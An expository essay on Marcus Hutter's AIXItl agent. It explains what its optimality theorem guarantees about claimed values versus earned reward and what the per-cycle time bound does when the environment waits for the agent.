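# What AIXItl's dominance claim means when the environment waits for the agent

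## What is AIXItl, and how does it take turns with its environment?

AIXItl is a mathematical design for a general-purpose decision-making program, meant to do well in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as the computable counterpart of AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. AIXItl competes with every program that is at most $l$ bits long and computes for at most $t$ steps before each action, and its name refers to these two limits. It needs far more time than any of those programs, on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per action. The extra time carries no penalty in Hutter's theory, because the environment waits until the agent has acted.

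The long report *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) first described AIXI and AIXItl, under the names AIξ and AIξ^tl. A short version, Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in December of that year. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) is a fuller introduction and appeared in a book in 2007. The theory is still a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, places "Universal AI" at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence and describes that endpoint as well understood theoretically.

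### A board without a clock

Suppose two people play chess without a clock, and one of them is the agent. The environment is everything else, including the board, the opponent, and whoever records the result. In each cycle, the agent makes a move, called an action, and the environment returns a percept. The percept consists of an observation, here the opponent's reply, and a numerical reward. Hutter also uses chess as an example, with one move per cycle. The reward stays at 0 until the game ends, when the agent gets 1 if it has won without making an illegal move.

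A policy is a program that takes the history, meaning all actions and percepts so far, and outputs the next action. "Push the leftmost pawn that can legally move" is a policy, and so is a strong chess program. The environment is also a program, or a probability distribution, and it turns the history and the latest action into the next percept. The agent tries to maximize its total reward up to some last cycle $m$. Considering only the next reward would not be enough in chess, where every reward before the final move is zero. Hutter adds that it would still not be enough with finer rewards, such as points for pieces still on the board.

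Finding the best behaviour is easy in principle when the environment program is known. Hutter assumes finitely many possible actions, percepts and cycles, so one can go through every possible behaviour and compare them. It becomes difficult when the agent does not know which program it faces.

### AIXI and the universal mixture

AIXI handles an unknown environment by considering all environment programs at once and giving more weight to the shorter ones. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, who used it in the 1960s to predict sequences. A program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit program gets about one millionth. The weighted sum over all environment programs is the universal mixture, written ξ. As the history grows, programs that would have produced other percepts drop out and the rest keep their weights, so the agent needs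 no further learning procedure.

In cycle $k$, AIXI then chooses the action

$$
y_k \;=\; \arg\max_{y}\;\; \max_{p \text{ that plays } y \text{ next}}\;\; \sum_{q \text{ that fits the history}} 2^{-\ell(q)} \; V(p,q),
$$

where $V(p,q)$ is the total reward from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$ if policy $p$ meets environment $q$. Put in words, AIXI takes each possible next action, finds the best policy that begins with it, averages that policy's future reward over all environments still in play, and picks the action with the highest average. The average for a given policy, after division by the total weight of the remaining programs, is the policy's value.

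For example, suppose only two environment programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. The best policy that begins with action A would earn 2 in the first environment and nothing in the second. The best policy that begins with B would earn 1 in the first and 6 in the second. A's value is (4·2 + 1·0)/5 = 1.6 and B's is (4·1 + 1·6)/5 = 2, so AIXI plays B, although A does better in the more probable environment.

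Hutter proves that the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities of any computable environment. The expected squared errors, summed over all cycles, stay below $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the true environment μ. Predicting the actual history well does not guarantee good actions, because planning also depends on histories that never occur. Hutter therefore calls AIXI "universally optimal" only as a claim that he expects to hold. He means that no program can learn or solve problems significantly faster "in terms of interaction cycles", a measure that counts exchanges with the environment and ignores the time spent thinking between them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about the ideal policy, which maximises expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account.

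### From AIXI to AIXItl

No computer can run AIXI. The sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which compute forever without writing the next percept, and no general method can pick those out in advance (this is Turing's halting problem). In 2003 Hutter thought that an algorithm could at least approximate AIXI's action by revising its answer until it settled on the right one, though without any signal that it had done so. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that no such algorithm exists. One does exist for a version of AIXI whose expected reward is within a small chosen amount ε of the best possible. But an agent that has to act at some point cannot keep revising forever, so it cannot use this method even for the ε version.

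So Hutter instead looked for an agent that does at least as well as any program of reasonable length that runs in a reasonable time per cycle. He assumed that some such program behaves intelligently, an assumption he calls the very basis of artificial intelligence. Ideally, the agent would use no more than $t$ steps per cycle and be at least as intelligent as every other agent with that limit. Hutter suspected that such an agent might not exist, so he settled for one that needs $c \cdot t$ steps per cycle, with the constant $c = 2^l$.

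The constant comes from an old idea that Hutter compares to typing monkeys, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare. There are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits. If an agent runs all of them for $t$ steps each, the output of the unknown good program must be among the results. The hard part is recognising it in limited time. AIXItl does this by requiring each candidate policy to estimate its own value, with a proof that it never overestimates, and then taking the action of the policy with the highest estimate.

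### Two machines joined by tapes

In Hutter's papers, the agent and the environment are both Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard formal model of a computer. It follows a fixed set of rules to read and write symbols on tapes, one elementary operation at a time. Each machine has a work tape that the other cannot read, and two further tapes connect them. The agent writes its actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes its percepts on the other for the agent to read. Once the interaction is under way, the machines take turns as follows.

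1. The environment writes a percept.
2. The agent reads the percept and computes on its work tape, for as many steps as it needs.
3. The agent writes an action.
4. The environment reads the action and computes, again for as many steps as it needs, until it has the next percept.

The first cycle starts at the third item, with an action and an empty history. The steps stay in order because, on the shared tapes, a reading head must always stay behind the writing head. A machine that has read everything the other has written can only wait.

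Hutter writes a deterministic environment as a function $q(y_{1:k}) = x_{1:k}$, which takes the agent's first $k$ actions and returns the first $k$ percepts. The number of steps the agent spent choosing those actions is not an input, so an agent that takes a century to choose them gets the same percepts as one that chooses the same actions in a millisecond.

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers write that while one machine computes its next output, the other is "effectively suspended". They call this arrangement locally synchronous. Agent and environment each have their own time, and the two are synchronized only when a percept or an action passes between them. Solomonoff's original papers on prediction used the same arrangement before Hutter adopted it for AIXI. People still describe the agent this way. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025),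 for example, presents AIXI's environment as a Turing machine with one-way input and output tapes and its own working tapes.

The environment waits for the agent, and the agent also waits for the environment. Zimmermann and colleagues note that the agent cannot tell whether the environment took a second or a billion years to produce the current percept. The agent loses nothing by waiting a billion years for a reply, or by taking that long to reply itself. The researchers also point out that an agent can learn to find a better action for the same situation or to find the same action sooner, but only the first improvement counts in the locally synchronous arrangement. They propose letting both machines run at once, because the world does not stop while we think.

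Hutter shows how to fit games from game theory in which two players choose at the same moment into the protocol. The environment computes the percept without using the agent's latest action, which makes the two choices independent. But the agent still has unlimited time to choose, and the environment still does nothing in the meantime.

### Cycles and steps

The model thus has two units of duration, cycles and steps. A cycle is one exchange of an action and a percept. A step is one elementary operation of the machine that runs the agent, and a cycle may contain any number of steps. Rewards arrive once per cycle, and horizons and learning speed are measured in cycles. Hutter suggests imagining a lifetime of around $2^{32}$ cycles, or about four billion, but that figure doesn't determine how many years the lifetime would last.

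Hutter uses a coded message to illustrate the difference between needing few cycles and needing few computation steps. RSA encryption uses a public number that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can decode the message quickly. Someone who knows only the product can still write a very short program that searches for the factors and then decodes the message. Because the program is short, AIXI gives it a high weight, so it has almost nothing to learn from experience and needs few cycles. But the program takes so many steps that it is hopelessly slow. Hutter considers separating these two kinds of efficiency a key insight that made an elegant account possible, but he acknowledges that "in the real world computation time matters, so we invented AIXItl".

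Some invented numbers show how much the two counts can differ. Suppose a candidate policy uses $t$ = 1 million steps per cycle, a game lasts 40 cycles, and both the policy and AIXItl run on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. The figures below are based on exactly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle for AIXItl and exclude the preparation it needs before the first move.

| Player | Cycles per game | Steps per cycle | Time per move | Time per game |
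|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate policy | 40 | $10^6$ | 1 millisecond | 0.04 seconds |
| AIXItl, $l$ = 40 bits | 40 | $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ | 35 years | 1,400 years |
| AIXItl, $l$ = 100 bits | 40 | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | $4 \times 10^{19}$ years | $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ years |

Forty bits are five typed characters, too few for any interesting chess program, and a hundred bits are not many more. If all three players win, the model gives them the same reward for the same 40 cycles. The limit $t$ doesn't distinguish them, because it applies to the policies that AIXItl examines and doesn't limit how long the examination takes.

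AIXItl may therefore spend on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps in every cycle, and the environment does not change during those steps. How useful is a guarantee of doing at least as well as every faster agent when the environment waits, and how much of that guarantee still holds if the environment changes before AIXItl has answered?

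## What exactly does the optimality theorem say?

Hutter's theorem guarantees that AIXItl always claims at least as much future reward as any candidate policy within its bounds claims. A claim is a number that a policy outputs with its action, as a lower bound on its own value. The theorem does not guarantee that AIXItl earns as much reward as those policies would have earned, and in the two-cycle example below it earns a tenth as much. People use the name AIXItl for two different designs, and the theorem applies to only one of them.

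### Two designs with one name

The most direct way to make AIXI computable is to shorten its list of environments. One keeps only the programs in the universal mixture that are at most $l$ bits long and need at most $t$ steps per cycle. Hutter defines this bounded mixture as

$$
\xi^{tl}(h) \;=\; \sum_{\rho:\;\ell(\rho)\le l,\;\,t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(h),
$$

where $h$ is a history and $\rho(h)$ is the probability that the environment program ρ gives to the percepts in $h$, given the actions. The agent then plans as AIXI does, with $\xi^{tl}$ in place of ξ. As both bounds grow, the bounded mixture approaches the full one.

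Many readers take this to be AIXItl. LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, defines AIXItl as a version of AIXI that considers only hypotheses within a length $l$ and a time $t$. The survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also puts the limits on the models of the environment, and it gives the computing time as $t \cdot 2^l$. But that figure belongs to Hutter's other design. An agent with the bounded mixture needs more time, because it has to evaluate every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. With $|Y|$ possible actions, $|X|$ possible percepts and $n$ cycles of lookahead, Hutter puts the cost per cycle at the order of

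$$
|Y|^{n}\,|X|^{n}\cdot 2^{l}\cdot t .
$$

In chess, each side has about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead even three cycles gives 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. The agent has to work through all of them for each of the $2^l$ programs.

Hutter tried this bounded-mixture design and gave it up. A planner that already knows the environment program and evaluates every line of play needs about $|Y|^n |X|^n \cdot t$ steps. The bounded-mixture agent matches any such planner using $2^l$ times its computing time, which is the kind of result Hutter was looking for. But a chess program that examines every line of play in a reasonable time plays very poorly, so Hutter calls the agent practically useless even if the factor $2^l$ did not matter. Good chess programs ignore most lines. A rule for ignoring lines is part of a policy, and the bounded mixture can't include one because it contains only models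 of the environment. The design also restarts its calculation in every cycle, and Hutter doubts that any practically interesting AI system works that way.

Hutter does see a use for the bounded mixture where the environment is easy to compute, as in many prediction and classification problems. Predicting the next bit of a sequence requires only one cycle of lookahead with two possible outcomes, so exhaustive planning adds almost no computation. Other environments may be hard to compute. His examples include games against a strong opponent, who is part of the environment, and the chemistry of biomolecules.

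Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, also takes AIXItl to be the agent with limits on environment models. His alternative, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), puts no limit on program length. It describes environments in a language whose programs always finish, such as a typed lambda calculus, so it doesn't need a time limit to catch endless loops. Long programs have little weight in the infinite sum over programs, so UCAI can compute each action's value digit by digit, and the leading digits become fixed after finitely many programs.

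The one remaining obstacle is a tie between two actions, because comparing equal numbers digit by digit never ends. Katayama removes ties by making tiny random changes to the programs' weights, and proves that the agent's action is then computable with probability 1. If a cycle has a deadline, the agent can choose at random among the actions tied on the digits computed so far. "More powerful" in his title means that UCAI can represent more environments than an agent with bounds $t$ and $l$ on its models. His result therefore does not compare UCAI with the agent in Hutter's theorem.

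The agent in the theorem follows what Hutter calls the best-vote algorithm, and here the bounds $t$ and $l$ apply to candidate policies. The candidates may use any method, including shortcuts, and may store information from one cycle to the next. In each cycle, a single policy determines the action. From here on, AIXItl means this agent.

### Policies with a claimed value

The ideal measure for comparing the candidates would be their value. If $h$ is the history before cycle $k$, Hutter writes the value of policy $p$ as

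$$
V_k^{p}(h) \;=\; \sum_{q \text{ that fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\bigl(r_k + \dots + r_m\bigr),
$$

where $r_k$ to $r_m$ are the rewards that $p$ receives if it takes over after $h$ and the environment is $q$. He leaves out the division by the total weight of the remaining programs, because the divisor is the same for all policies and does not change their order.

No program can compute this sum exactly, but a program can approximate it from below by running more and more environment programs and adding their rewards as the results come in. Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, so the total can only rise. But getting a good approximation this way takes about as long as approximating AIXI's own action, which AIXItl was supposed to avoid. Each candidate therefore has to supply its own estimate, so in cycle $k$ it outputs an action $y_k$ and a claimed value $w_k$.

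Without a further rule, the winner would be whichever program writes down the largest number. Hutter therefore admits only programs that never claim more than their value. He calls this property valid approximation, or VA:

$$
\mathrm{VA}(p) \;\iff\; w_k^{p}(h) \,\le\, V_k^{p}(h) \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h .
$$

The condition covers every history, including those in which $p$ would have acted differently. A policy may lose the vote for twenty cycles, win the next one, and then have to continue from a position that other policies produced. Each candidate therefore receives the actual past actions as input along with the percepts.

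A program may always claim less than the true value. A program that claims 0 in every cycle is a valid approximation, since a sum of non-negative rewards cannot be less than 0. A program can also check its own claim by trying to justify it in each cycle and claiming 0 whenever it fails. To prove that such a program is valid, one only has to show that the check works. Katayama remarks that AIXItl is the only one of Hutter's agents that needs rewards to be non-negative. It needs this because a claim of 0 must never exceed the true value.

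Hutter argues that a fast policy can justify a high claim, even though the value depends on environment programs that can be extremely slow, because a proof can replace the calculation. His example is the digits of π, which a short program may compute slowly and a longer one quickly. Someone who has proved that the two programs have the same output can use the quick one and still rely on facts about the slow one. Similarly, a policy could have a proven lower bound on its value without ever running the short, slow programs that contribute most to the sum. Hutter also argues that, given enough time, provably valid programs can make claims arbitrarily close to the highest value that any policy can reach.

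### The nine steps

Besides $t$ and $l$, AIXItl has a third setting, a bound $l_P$ on proof length. The algorithm runs its first four steps before its first action.

1. AIXItl writes out every binary string of length $l_P$ and reads each as a possible proof in a fixed system of formal logic. It keeps every program $p$ for which one of the strings proves VA($p$).
2. It discards the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
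3. It puts a timer on the rest. If a program has not answered within $t$ steps in some cycle, AIXItl stops it, sets its claim to 0 and assigns it an arbitrary action.
4. It sets the cycle counter $k$ to 1.

It then repeats the remaining steps in every cycle.

5. AIXItl runs every program that it has kept on the history so far. Each program continues from where it stopped in the previous cycle, with the latest action and percept added to its input.
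6. It selects the program with the highest claim $w_k$.
7. It outputs that program's action.
8. It receives the next percept from the environment.
9. It raises $k$ by one and returns to step 5.

Hutter compares this procedure to one aspect of human thinking. A person who must react imagines several possible reactions, estimates the consequences of each as accurately as time allows, and chooses the best. AIXItl also requires rigorous proofs for its estimates and finds them by blind search. Hutter holds that these differences make AIXItl slower than human thinking but do not make its results worse.

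The proof in step 1 is about the program without the timer in step 3, which can make the program's claim less reliable. If a program answers quickly now but would need more than $t$ steps in a later cycle, its present claim may depend on a later action that the timer will prevent.

### The theorem and its costs

Hutter ranks candidates by what he calls the effective intelligence order. Program $p$ ranks at least as high as program $p'$, written $p \succeq^{c} p'$, if it never claims less:

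$$
p \succeq^{c} p' \;\iff\; w_k^{p}(h) \,\ge\, w_k^{p'}(h) \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h .
$$

The order is partial, so if one program claims more in openings and another in endgames, neither ranks above the other. A ranking must hold across infinitely many histories, so no finite number of tests can confirm it, though a single history can refute it. Elsewhere in the theory, Hutter orders programs by value itself, and he says the order by claims can be seen as an approximation to that order.

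In his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the result is Theorem 14. Let $p$ be any program that meets these conditions:

- $p$ outputs a claim and an action in every cycle;
- its length is at most $l$ bits;
- it needs at most $t$ steps per cycle;
- a proof of VA($p$) exists that is at most $l_P$ bits long.

Then AIXItl ranks at least as high as $p$ in the effective intelligence order. AIXItl depends on $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ but not on $p$, so the same agent ranks at least as high as every such program.

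Hutter says the theorem is easy to see, and the proof takes only a few lines. A program that meets the conditions survives the first two steps, and the timer never interrupts it, so it is among the programs that AIXItl runs in step 5. AIXItl selects the program with the highest claim in step 6, so the selected claim is at least as high as that of any program meeting the conditions. The order also requires a claim from AIXItl itself, and AIXItl adopts the claim of the program it selects.

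The theorem also gives three costs:

| Quantity | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | $\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P)$ bits |
| Preparation before the first cycle | $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps |
| Computing time in each cycle | $2^{l} \cdot t$ steps |

AIXItl's own program is short because it consists of a fixed procedure and the three bounds written as numbers. The preparation checks $2^{l_P}$ strings, each in about $l_P^2$ steps, so it will usually take far longer than the cycles that follow. A proof about a program has to contain the program, so $l_P$ must be larger than $l$, and Hutter expects it to be much larger.

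In the earlier chess table, AIXItl with $l$ = 100 bits needed about 10³⁶ steps per cycle. If $l_P$ is 1,000 bits, or 125 typed characters, the preparation adds about 10³⁰⁷ steps, again taking the order of magnitude as exact. AIXItl would have to run for about 10²⁷¹ cycles before the cycles had taken as many steps in total as the preparation. Hutter concedes that the preparation somewhat limits the practical significance of the bound on time per cycle. He mentions a separately published method that avoids the factor $2^l$ but requires an even larger fixed number of steps at the start.

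### Which policies does the theorem cover?

The best-known description of AIXItl is much simpler than the theorem. In the abstract of *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) calls it "superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent". The web page for his later book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* has the same phrase. The word "space" is misleading because it normally refers to memory, while $l$ limits program length. In another version of the 2000 paper, Hutter writes "length l" instead. Other abstracts use the more careful phrase "effectively more intelligent", where "effectively" refers to the order by claims. Hutter is also more exact in the main text of the 2000 paper, where he writes only that AIXItl always has a higher rating than the policies it covers.

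"Any other agent" is too broad. An ordinary chess program, for example, outputs only moves. If it is short and fast enough, one can make it meet the theorem's conditions by adding a claim of 0 to each move, provided that $l_P$ leaves room for the simple proof. But the theorem then implies only that AIXItl claims at least 0 wherever the chess program claims 0, not that AIXItl plays chess at least as well.

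To get a stronger guarantee from the theorem, the chess program would need high claims and a proof that they are valid. A claim is a bound on reward, averaged over all environment programs that fit the history. "This move wins the queen" is a good reason for a move, but it could be very hard to turn into such a bound. Hutter lists as a limitation that some policies might find good actions quickly but need an unreasonable amount of time to justify them with a high claim. He doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, a policy can produce good actions without any process of justification, but accepts that the justification may not translate into a reasonable estimate of value in the time available.

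Another limitation is that a valid policy may have no usable proof. VA($p$) can be true but unprovable in the chosen system of logic, or its shortest proof can be longer than $l_P$. AIXItl ignores such a policy however well it performs. Raising $l_P$ lets in more policies, but each additional bit doubles the number of strings AIXItl has to check.

The chess program shows how far the popular wording is from the theorem. One would expect an agent "superior to any other" of its kind to at least match that program. Hutter encourages this expectation in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* when he writes, more loosely, that AIXItl can do every job as well as the best agent within the bounds, apart from the factor $2^l$ and a huge preparation time. The theorem is about agents' claims rather than how well they do the job.

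### Claimed value and earned reward

Claims and reward can differ even when all policies are provably valid. The following example illustrates this in one known environment with two cycles. Because there is only one environment, a policy's value is the reward it will receive.

Suppose the agent earns no reward in cycle 1, whatever it does. In cycle 2, it can open a red box for a reward of 10 or a blue box for a reward of 1. The only candidate policies are A, which always opens the red box, and B, which always opens the blue one.

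| | Claim in cycle 1 | Claim in cycle 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Policy B alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AIXItl | 10 (from A) | 1 (from B) | 1 |

Both policies are valid approximations. A's first claim is correct, and its second is too low, which the definition allows. AIXItl follows A in cycle 1 because 10 is the higher claim. In cycle 2, B claims 1 and A claims 0, so AIXItl follows B and opens the blue box. It earns 1, although following A in both cycles would have earned 10. The theorem still holds because in each cycle AIXItl's claim, 10 and then 1, is at least as high as either policy's.

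The table also shows that AIXItl is not itself a valid approximation in this example, because it takes over A's claim of 10 in cycle 1 and goes on to earn 1. A's claim was correct on the assumption that A would choose in both cycles, but AIXItl switched to another policy after the first.

A slightly better version of A could solve the problem. It would remember its claim from cycle 1, subtract the reward received since then and claim 10 again in cycle 2. If that version also fits within the three bounds, AIXItl follows it in both cycles and earns 10. In a fully predictable environment, remembering and subtracting require only a few extra bits.

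It no longer works once the environment contains chance. Suppose the red box contains either 20 or nothing, with equal probability. The percept in cycle 1 is an encrypted message that reveals which, and no program within the bounds can decode it. Policy A can still validly claim 10 in cycle 1, its average reward. In cycle 2 its value is either 20 or 0, depending on the message. A valid claim must not exceed the value after any message, and A cannot distinguish the messages, so it must claim 0. B claims 1 as before. AIXItl again opens the blue box and earns 1, while A would earn 10 on average.

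Claims do carry over to reward under an additional condition. Take a known environment with a fixed last cycle, and write $w_k^{*}$ for the highest claim in cycle $k$. The condition is that in every cycle and on every history

$$
w_k^{*} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_k + w_{k+1}^{*}\,\bigr],
$$

so that the next reward and the next winning claim together make up, on average, for the present claim. One can then reason backwards from the end. In the last cycle, AIXItl takes the winner's action and earns what the winner would have earned, which is at least the winner's claim. If AIXItl earns at least its claim from cycle $k+1$ onward, the condition ensures that it also does so from cycle $k$ onward. In the example with the known boxes the condition fails in cycle 1, since 10 is more than 0 + 1.

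The condition always holds if every policy claims its exact value. AIXItl then earns, on average, at least as much as each candidate would have earned alone, and switching between policies can only help. Under the universal mixture, however, no program can compute exact values, which is why Hutter worked with lower bounds.

Hutter recognises that switching policies can cause trouble, because one policy may steer the environment toward situations it specialises in, and a different policy may be unable to continue from there. His example is again chess, where it is usually very difficult to take over another player's game. He thinks there is probably no problem if the environment consists of independent episodes, such as separate games, because AIXItl can then change policies between them. But the two cycles with the boxes form a single episode, and AIXItl changes policies in the middle of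 it.

Larger bounds should reduce the loss. If Hutter is right about provably valid programs, the highest claims approach the highest value that any policy can reach as $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ grow, and the condition above then comes close to holding. In 2000 Hutter stated that AIXItl converges to the behaviour of AIXI, but by 2003 he wrote only that he expected this "in some sense". He was right to be cautious. If AIXItl's actions always settled on AIXI's, one could approximate AIXI's action by running AIXItl with larger and larger bounds, and Leike and Hutter later proved that no such approximation is possible. One reason is that two actions can have the same value, and ever better estimates may then never show which of them AIXI would take. Their proof still allows a weaker kind of convergence, in which AIXItl's expected reward approaches AIXI's.

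Katayama's comparison of AIXItl with UCAI is between classes of environment models, so it does not address the gap between claims and reward. The abstract of *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), mentions other ways to approximate AIXI, including context tree weighting, which efficiently averages over many simple prediction models, and Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by sampling possible futures. The abstract does not mention AIXItl.

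### An agent outside its own time bound

The phrase "any other time t and space l bounded agent" also wrongly suggests that AIXItl is itself such an agent. Its program may well be shorter than $l$ bits, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the bounds. But its computing time per cycle is far above $t$, so the timer in step 3 would stop it if it were a candidate in its own list.

Hutter writes that his original ideal, an agent limited to $t$ steps that matches every other agent with that limit, would be the final goal of AI research, if AI is possible at all. He doubts that such an agent exists, by analogy with prediction. A probability measure is universal within a class if it belongs to the class and, for each other member, gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that member gives it. The class of all computable measures has no universal member. For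 any computable measure, we can build a sequence by always adding the bit to which the measure gives the lower probability. After $n$ bits, the measure gives this sequence a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. Another computable measure gives it probability 1, so no fixed fraction is small enough.

The analogy does not prove that the ideal agent is impossible, and Hutter says only that the agent "may" not exist. Building the difficult sequence takes more time than running the measure, so the same argument does not immediately work for a class with a strict time limit. Hutter also thinks that removing the factor $2^l$ from AIXItl without giving up universality will almost certainly be very difficult.

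## What does the time bound do if the environment waits?

In a waiting environment, the bound $t$ affects the outcome only by limiting which policies can determine AIXItl's next action. By the definition of value, answering in a tenth of the permitted time doesn't raise a policy's value, and computing $2^l$ times as long as the policies it examines doesn't lower AIXItl's.

### Why speed does not change a policy's value

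The environment receives the agent's actions but not the number of steps taken to compute them. If two policies, Quick and Slow, choose the same action on every history, they receive the same percepts in every cycle of any environment program $q$, even if Quick needs a thousand steps per cycle and Slow needs a billion. The total reward $V(p,q)$ is the sum of the rewards in these percepts, so it is the same for both policies. Their value under the universal mixture is a weighted sum of these totals over all $q$, so it is also the same.

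Randomness in the environment doesn't change this. For an environment with known probabilities μ, Hutter multiplies the total reward of each possible future by its probability given the history and the actions, then adds up the results. The policy affects this sum only through its actions.

No environment in the universal mixture penalises an agent for deliberating longer, even though the mixture includes every computable environment. Some of its programs simulate clocks, markets and predators, but the number of times a simulated clock ticks can depend only on the agent's actions, not on how long the agent took to choose them.

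Hutter accounts for impatience, but he measures delay in cycles. He notes that delaying good outputs for a marginal gain is often undesirable, and one of his remedies is to multiply the reward in cycle $k$ by $\gamma^k$, with γ below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives ten cycles later is worth about 10 percent less, while 10²⁰ additional computation steps within the same cycle don't change its value. Similarly, an agent that plays a series of chess games within a fixed lifetime should try to win each game in few moves so that it can win more games, but it has no reason to find those moves quickly. Katayama writes "interaction step" instead of "time step" to avoid confusing the two measures.

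Any finite delay leaves the agent's reward unchanged, but if a policy computes forever, the environment also waits forever and no further reward arrives. AIXItl can't tell in general whether a program that has not answered yet is slow or will never answer, so it needs a time limit.

### The timer as a rule of admission

Only the timer in step 3 of the algorithm penalizes a policy for being slow. A policy that exceeds the time limit gets a claim of 0, which is lower than every positive claim.

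Suppose $t$ is 1 million steps, and three valid policies are given the same chess position. A win is worth 1, and each policy's claimed value is a lower bound on its expected result.

| Policy | Steps it needs | Claim it would make | Claim after the timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careful | 990,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Late | 1,000,001 | 0.95 | 0 |

AIXItl follows Careful, which uses 990 times as many steps as Quick and claims 0.01 more. Late would have claimed far more, but it exceeds the limit by one step, so AIXItl ignores it. If Careful and Quick propose the same move, the additional 989,000 steps improve only the justification for it.

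A real trade-off between speed and quality would produce a different ranking. If each step subtracted one ten-millionth of a win, for example, Late would still be worth 0.85, Quick just under 0.60 and Careful only 0.51. The timer instead admits or rejects a policy in each cycle, and among the admitted policies only the claim matters.

Below the limit, slowness can be an advantage, because a policy can use the extra steps to justify a higher claim. Hutter describes a family of simple policies that work this way. The policy $p_i$ calculates better and better lower bounds on the highest value that any policy can reach. After $i$ steps it stops, claims the best bound so far and plays the corresponding action. As $i$ grows, the claims approach that highest value. The slowest admitted policy in this family claims at least as much as any other admitted policy in it.

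More basically, the timer also keeps AIXItl from getting stuck on a program that never outputs anything. Hutter's formal definition of valid approximation requires only that if a program outputs a claim, the claim does not exceed the program's value. A program that loops forever without output satisfies this trivially, and it may be quite easy to prove that it does. Such a program passes the first two steps of the algorithm. Without the timer, AIXItl would start it in step 5 and never reach step 6.

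Katayama's UCAI needs no time limit to avoid endless loops because its environment models always finish. One could change AIXItl similarly by also requiring a proof that each candidate policy answers in every cycle. The bound $t$ would then be unnecessary. The modified agent would reject policies that always answer but have no short proof that they do. It might also take extremely long to choose each action, but this would not reduce its reward in an environment that waits.

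Each candidate policy gets only $t$ steps per cycle, so a longer computation takes several cycles. If $t$ is 1 million, a policy that needs 3 million steps to find a good move can store its intermediate results and finish in the third cycle. In the first two cycles it still has to output something, perhaps any legal move with a claim of 0. Other policies then determine those moves, so the position has changed by the third cycle and the policy may have found its move too late. AIXItl itself runs all the candidates to the limit before it acts, but the position stays the same in the meantime because the environment waits.

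### Why no finite limit is best

Raising $t$ never lowers the highest claim on a given history, if $l$ and $l_P$ stay the same. To see this, write $w^p(h)$ for the claim that program $p$ would make on history $h$ without a timer. With the timer, the claim becomes

$$
c_t^{\,p}(h) \;=\;
\begin{cases}
w^{p}(h) & \text{if } p \text{ answers within } t \text{ steps,}\\[2pt]
0 & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
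$$

and the highest claim is $W_t(h) = \max_p c_t^{\,p}(h)$. The result is that

$$
t \le t' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W_t(h) \,\le\, W_{t'}(h) .
$$

The list of programs after the first two steps depends on $l_P$ and $l$, but not on $t$. A program that answers within $t$ steps also answers within any larger limit $t'$ and makes the same claim. A program cut off at $t$ has a claim of 0, and the larger limit either leaves this at 0 or replaces it with the program's own claim. So raising the time limit can't lower the maximum claim.

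The argument needs two small assumptions. First, the list includes some quick program that always claims 0. Without it, admitting a valid program that claims a negative number could replace a 0 with something lower. Second, interrupting a program in one cycle does not lead it to make claims in later cycles that it would not have made anyway.

The earlier example with the boxes showed that a higher claim does not always bring a higher reward. Raising $t$ can even lower the reward. Suppose that in cycle 1 the agent can either take 2 coins, after which nothing more happens, or enter a corridor. In cycle 2, the corridor offers a red box with 10 coins and a blue box with 1, and the agent may open only one. Policy B takes the 2 coins, but would open the blue box if it were in the corridor. Its claims are exact. Policy A enters the corridor and opens the red box, but it needs more steps than B.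 It claims 10 in cycle 1 and 0 in cycle 2, which is too low.

With a small $t$ that excludes A, AIXItl follows B and earns 2. With a larger $t$, it follows A into the corridor, but B's claim of 1 is then higher than A's claim of 0, so AIXItl switches to B, opens the blue box, and earns 1. The larger limit raises the highest claim in cycle 1 from 2 to 10 but halves the total reward. The loss comes from switching policies, not from the time AIXItl spent. The example is not a general reason to keep $t$ small, since a still larger limit might admit a version of A that claims 10 in both cycles.

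So $t$ has to be finite, or AIXItl may never act, but the model gives no reason to prefer one finite value to a larger one. As long as $l$ is large enough to write down the number $i$, and $l_P$ is large enough for the proof, a larger $t$ allows more members of the family $p_i$, whose claims are at least as close to the highest possible value. Hutter calls the time limit "reasonable" and adds that it is not necessary to discuss what this means. By contrast, he discusses at length how many cycles ahead the agent should plan, because that choice changes which actions are best.

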